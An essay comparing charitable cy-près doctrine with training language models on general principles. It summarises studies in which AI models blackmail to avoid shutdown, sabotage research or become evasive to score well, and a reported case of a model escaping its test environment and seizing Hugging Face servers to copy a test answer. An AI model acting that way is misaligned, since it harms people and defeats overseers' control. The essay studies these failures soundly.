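For some gifts, English law does not look for the donor's intention at all. If a specific appeal fails, the Act treats money from collecting boxes as given for charity generally. It usually does the same with a single gift of £120 or less, unless the donor asked in writing to have it back. These rules rest on an open presumption that small donors would prefer another charity to a refund, which seems more honest than attributing a detailed philosophy to someone who gave a pound.

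Even people who knew the donor can disagree with the court. In *Attorney General v. Garrison*, the sequel to the Jackson case, four trustees still wanted the schools to receive no more than $5,000, but the court held that its decree required the money to go to the schools. One of the four was the donor's brother Edmund. In a letter summarised by Digital Commonwealth, he doubted that the court had any right to rule on the legacy, since the donor had told the trustees to spend it at their own discretion.

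### What a taxonomy of purposes leaves out

The *Restatement* includes a subsumption test, since the new purpose must fall within the donor's general intention. But the general category has to come from the donor. In the old English case *Da Costa v. De Pas*, a donor left money for an assembly to read Jewish law, and the Crown gave it to a Christian chapel. Both uses fall under religious instruction, but the chapel was far from what the donor wanted. The Massachusetts court cited the case as an abuse of royal power that no American court could repeat.

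Two gifts for freeing slaves show that the same purpose can also lead to different substitutes:

- In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 "to redeem poor slaves" without naming a country. After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, the Court of Chancery used the fund to educate the people who had been freed there.
- In 1723 Thomas Betton left half the income from a fund to free British slaves in Turkey or Barbary. When hardly any could be found, the money went to charity schools in England and Wales.

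A program that measured closeness in a taxonomy would probably have sent Betton's money to the freed slaves too. Lord Cottenham rejected that use because Betton had limited his gift to Turkey and Barbary. He chose schools instead, partly because Betton had left another share of the income to charity schools in London.

To apply cy-près, a program would need to know which parts of the purpose the donor would have given up, and in what order. It would also need a standard for when the original purpose has failed and a record of who may approve a substitute. The firm that sold encrypted customer data would have a weak case on all three points, because it could still have refused to sell, it chose the substitute itself, and it could have asked its customers what they would give up.

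Donors can supply some of this information themselves. Dale suggests that Buck's will could have included the sentence "I intend the Marin-only limitation regardless of the value of my residuary estate", or, more briefly, "I really mean it!"

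## Training a language model on one general principle

Developers of language models sometimes hope that a model trained on a general value will also acquire the specific commitments beneath it, much as a court redirecting a charitable gift works out a specific use from the donor's general intention. Nobody would then have to list those commitments. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which also produced the taxonomy of Claude's values, tested this with a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". Training on it instilled many of the commitments they hoped for, but unevenly, and experiments in 2026 have had equally mixed results.

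### One principle against five traits

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a method in which written principles, called a constitution, replace people's judgements about which answers are harmful:

1. A language model writes two answers to a question.
2. A second model reads the question, both answers and one of the principles, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one by that principle.
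3. The researchers train a third model, the preference model, on many such comparisons until it can score answers by itself.
4. They use its scores as rewards to train a chatbot.

Kundu and colleagues wrote two constitutions. The specific one targeted five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having an identity. The general one consisted of nine versions of the "good for humanity" principle. Under one version, the better answer is the one that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. They studied what models write and do not assume that models really desire anything.

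| Preference model | Questions it learned from | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | About the five traits | Four for each trait |
| Good for humanity, same questions | The same questions and answers | Nine general ones |
| Good for humanity, broader questions | 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits | Nine general ones |

The first two models differ only in their principles, so comparing them isolates the principles' effect. But the general constitution was less general than it sounds, because several of its versions concerned whether the AI puts humanity's good above its own interests, which comes close to naming the desires for power and survival. Even the broader questions all concerned potentially troubling traits, and a model wrote them by imitating examples about the original five traits. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can apply a general principle to problems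 that people have already picked out, not whether it would notice those problems unaided.

### Where the general principle fell short

The researchers tested the preference models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, each with about 1,000 items, covering the five traits and related ones such as discomfort at lacking power. One item asks whether the AI would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals, and the harmless answer is "no". A model's score is the share of items on which it rates the harmless answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

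On average, the trait model did slightly better than the two general ones. The gap almost disappeared on some traits, but on the desire for self-identity, the general models preferred the harmless answer just under 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection with the good of humanity. That seems right, since it is easier to see how a power-hungry AI could hurt people than how one that claims an identity would. Getting from the principle to a trait is a kind of specification, like getting from animal welfare to 450 cm², and it needs a further premise about what is bad for people.

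The researchers trained preference models with between 6.4 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the general principle was effective only at 175 billion. The trait models also improved sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion, but the 52-billion version already handled risk-taking and the desire for power reasonably well. Naming a trait seems to have helped models that could not infer its relevance from the general principle alone.

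The general models were better than the trait model at recognising ordinary harms, such as toxic answers or advice on breaking the law. Both beat it on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful, and the one trained on broader questions also beat a model trained on human feedback about harmlessness. Larger trait models recognised the traits better than smaller ones did, but ordinary harms worse. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a general principle can partly replace a long list of detailed ones, which still give finer control over particular harms.

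### After reinforcement learning

The researchers then used the general preference model's scores to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, and compared them with a chatbot trained on a more conventional constitution about harm. For the comparison, they chose 65 questions about the five traits, all of which an earlier chatbot had repeatedly answered badly. One question was what the chatbot would do if other people might take away something essential to its survival. The conventionally trained chatbot suggested hiding the thing and building its own power. A chatbot trained on the general principle and on helpfulness answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. Across the 65 questions, the chatbots trained on the general principle expressed much less desire for things like power and survival, although the trait model, rather than a person, judged the answers.

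Crowdworkers who talked to the chatbots found the one trained on both the general principle and helpfulness about as helpful as the conventional one and nearly as harmless. A chatbot trained on the general principle alone did worse. After about 250 training steps, it became evasive and kept referring people to human experts. Evasive answers rarely endanger humanity, so they may have been an easy way to score well.

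Both of these chatbots also stopped expressing opinions on most subjects. They declined to take a view when asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants. None of the nine principles mentions neutrality, though it may be a good policy for a chatbot. The training evidently added something to the principles, which a valid deduction can't do. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model trained on a general principle may look robustly harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways.

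### Which training carried over in 2026

Language models now act as agents that read email and use software, so researchers can test what they do as well as what they say. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

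| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

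The last two kinds of training did equally well on this test, but only the benefit of training on advice carried over to different situations. Training on similar temptations did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits, although in its training examples a human faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

The models' explanations suggest why reasons helped. In one scenario, an AI is assigned the goal of serving American interests, and an employee called Kyle plans to wipe it. Models that chose blackmail often argued that they had to use Kyle's affair against him because they could not serve American interests once shut down. The firm that sold encrypted data reasoned similarly when it used a general value to excuse breaking a specific commitment. After the advice training, a model in the Kyle scenario wrote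 that having the goal did not justify every means of pursuing it.

General principles alone do not explain this result. Claude wrote the advice from separate sections of Anthropic's current constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant section. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour, and that doing both works best.

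The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. At best, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't mention the blackmail scenario, so the training did generalize. But a model that still blackmails people in almost a fifth of cases has not acquired a commitment against blackmail.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against one kind of failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This looks like a counterexample to Kutasov and colleagues' finding about narrow training. One possible explanation is that the new tests still measured the kind of failure that the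 training targeted, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' audits covered many kinds of misconduct.

OpenAI reported broad improvements after rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, so the 2023 result at 175 billion parameters did not mark a permanent threshold for this sort of learning. They got much weaker results on other models, and suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

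Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Pachocki (2026), of OpenAI, calls generalisation the "fundamental challenge" of alignment in *An Alien Mind*, because smarter models work in settings increasingly unlike their training (quoted by Reece, 2026, in *Alignment and distrust*).

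### Why carry-over is not subsumption

Suppose that seeking power is always bad for humanity (SeekingPower ⊑ BadForHumanity). A ban on doing what is bad for humanity then applies to seeking power too, because the direction table allows prohibitions to pass down. Any program that reasons correctly from these premises will derive the ban on seeking power, which covers every instance equally. Training a language model on the general ban produces much less uniform results.

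Carry-over comes in degrees, and a single failure rate may not show how the failures are distributed. Suppose two models each misbehave in 3% of 1,000 test scenarios. One might fail occasionally in every kind of scenario, while the other fails all 30 scenarios that involve forging a document and passes the rest. The second model has learned nothing about forgery, but it has the same score as the first.

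Irrelevant details can also change the result. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although a ban on sabotage derived from the value of honesty would not depend on the AI's name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe, so a model can learn a principle as a fact about someone else.

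What a model learns about one trait can even carry over to sibling traits, which can't happen through subsumption. The 2023 trait model learned to mark down expressions of narcissism and psychopathy with acceptable accuracy, though it was trained only on the five other traits. A ban on seeking power implies nothing about narcissism, so training helped here because it generalizes more loosely than logic.

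But a model can also follow one specific rule while breaking related ones. According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家*, a Chinese news article about Pachocki's essay, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment to find the answer to a test question. It took control of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied the answer from a database. Throughout, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people to gain access, but broke their other principles. Anyone who had tested only that rule might have concluded that the agents respected other people's security.

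Carry-over is closer to the default rules in the discussion of kindness, since both allow exceptions, but a default rule has a stated scope and carry-over does not. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, separate properties that things have in principle, such as tigers' stripes, from those that are merely common, such as radios in cars. They found that earlier language models tracked how common a property was but struggled with this distinction, and that GPT-4 succeeded. A capable model may therefore understand the difference between "this AI must not seek power" and "this AI seldom seeks power", but after training on the first, only the second may be true of it.

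Inferring a principle from behaviour is no safer. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes using language models to find principles that would explain people's choices between chatbot answers. One set of principles stressed understanding and relationships, while another stressed practical advice and avoiding repetition. The two sets predicted new choices about equally well, with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy. A model's good behaviour could likewise fit "do what's best for humanity" or a quite different rule that agrees with it on the test.

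### Who decides what is good for humanity

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their general principle has a "potentially huge problem" because it leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity. That interpretation presumably comes from the model's initial training text, so it will depend on culture, language and era. For example, people disagree about whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. A model trained on the general principle will still favour some answer, but that answer won't come from the principle, and the developers may not know where it came from.

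Caputo (2026) develops this objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* by comparing models with judges. Judges look for patterns in precedents, much as models do in training data. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge must choose among them by appealing to something like justice or good policy. A model told to do what is good for humanity is in a similar position, but it takes even the meaning of "good" from its training data. A judge also gives reasons that later courts can examine. Kutasov and colleagues' models gave reasons too, but a written explanation may not reveal what produced the decision.

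One response is to write everything down. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) does this for programs that label conversations. Its definition of harassment alone runs to over 300 lines, and each rule resolves some borderline case that would otherwise stay open. The aim is for the document to settle the answer, rather than the assumptions of whoever applies it. This is a sensible way to sort messages into categories, because people can collect borderline cases and add rules for them. Writing rules for everything an agent might do with a company's email account would be much harder.

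The usual reply to the objection is that lists miss cases nobody foresaw. Caputo cites H. L. A. Hart, who thought rule-makers are handicapped because they don't know all the facts that will arise and their own aims are partly undecided. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Claude's earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in particular situations. In the newer one, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic grants that rules are predictable and easier to check, but warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new ones.

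The reply is correct about lists, and the Hugging Face incident shows how an agent can keep a rule and still do damage elsewhere. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because judgement that adapts to new situations still draws largely on the training data. The same Chinese article reports Pachocki's view that a model with broadly good values can learn to rationalise bad conduct when developers push it hard enough to solve difficult problems. Specific rules at least make such conduct easier to recognise, because an inspector can tell whether an agent broke into a server more easily than whether it did what was best for humanity.

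A model also can't learn some commitments from a general value, however good its training. Suppose the firm puts a model trained to "protect customers' privacy" in charge of its dealings with brokers. The model may identify blackmail as wrong without being told, but it can't infer that this firm promised not to sell data, since another firm might sell data with its customers' consent. Somebody has to supply the promise. A different general principle then becomes useful, because "keep the firm's promises" and "the firm promised not to sell customer data" together entail that the model must not sell the data, encrypted or otherwise.
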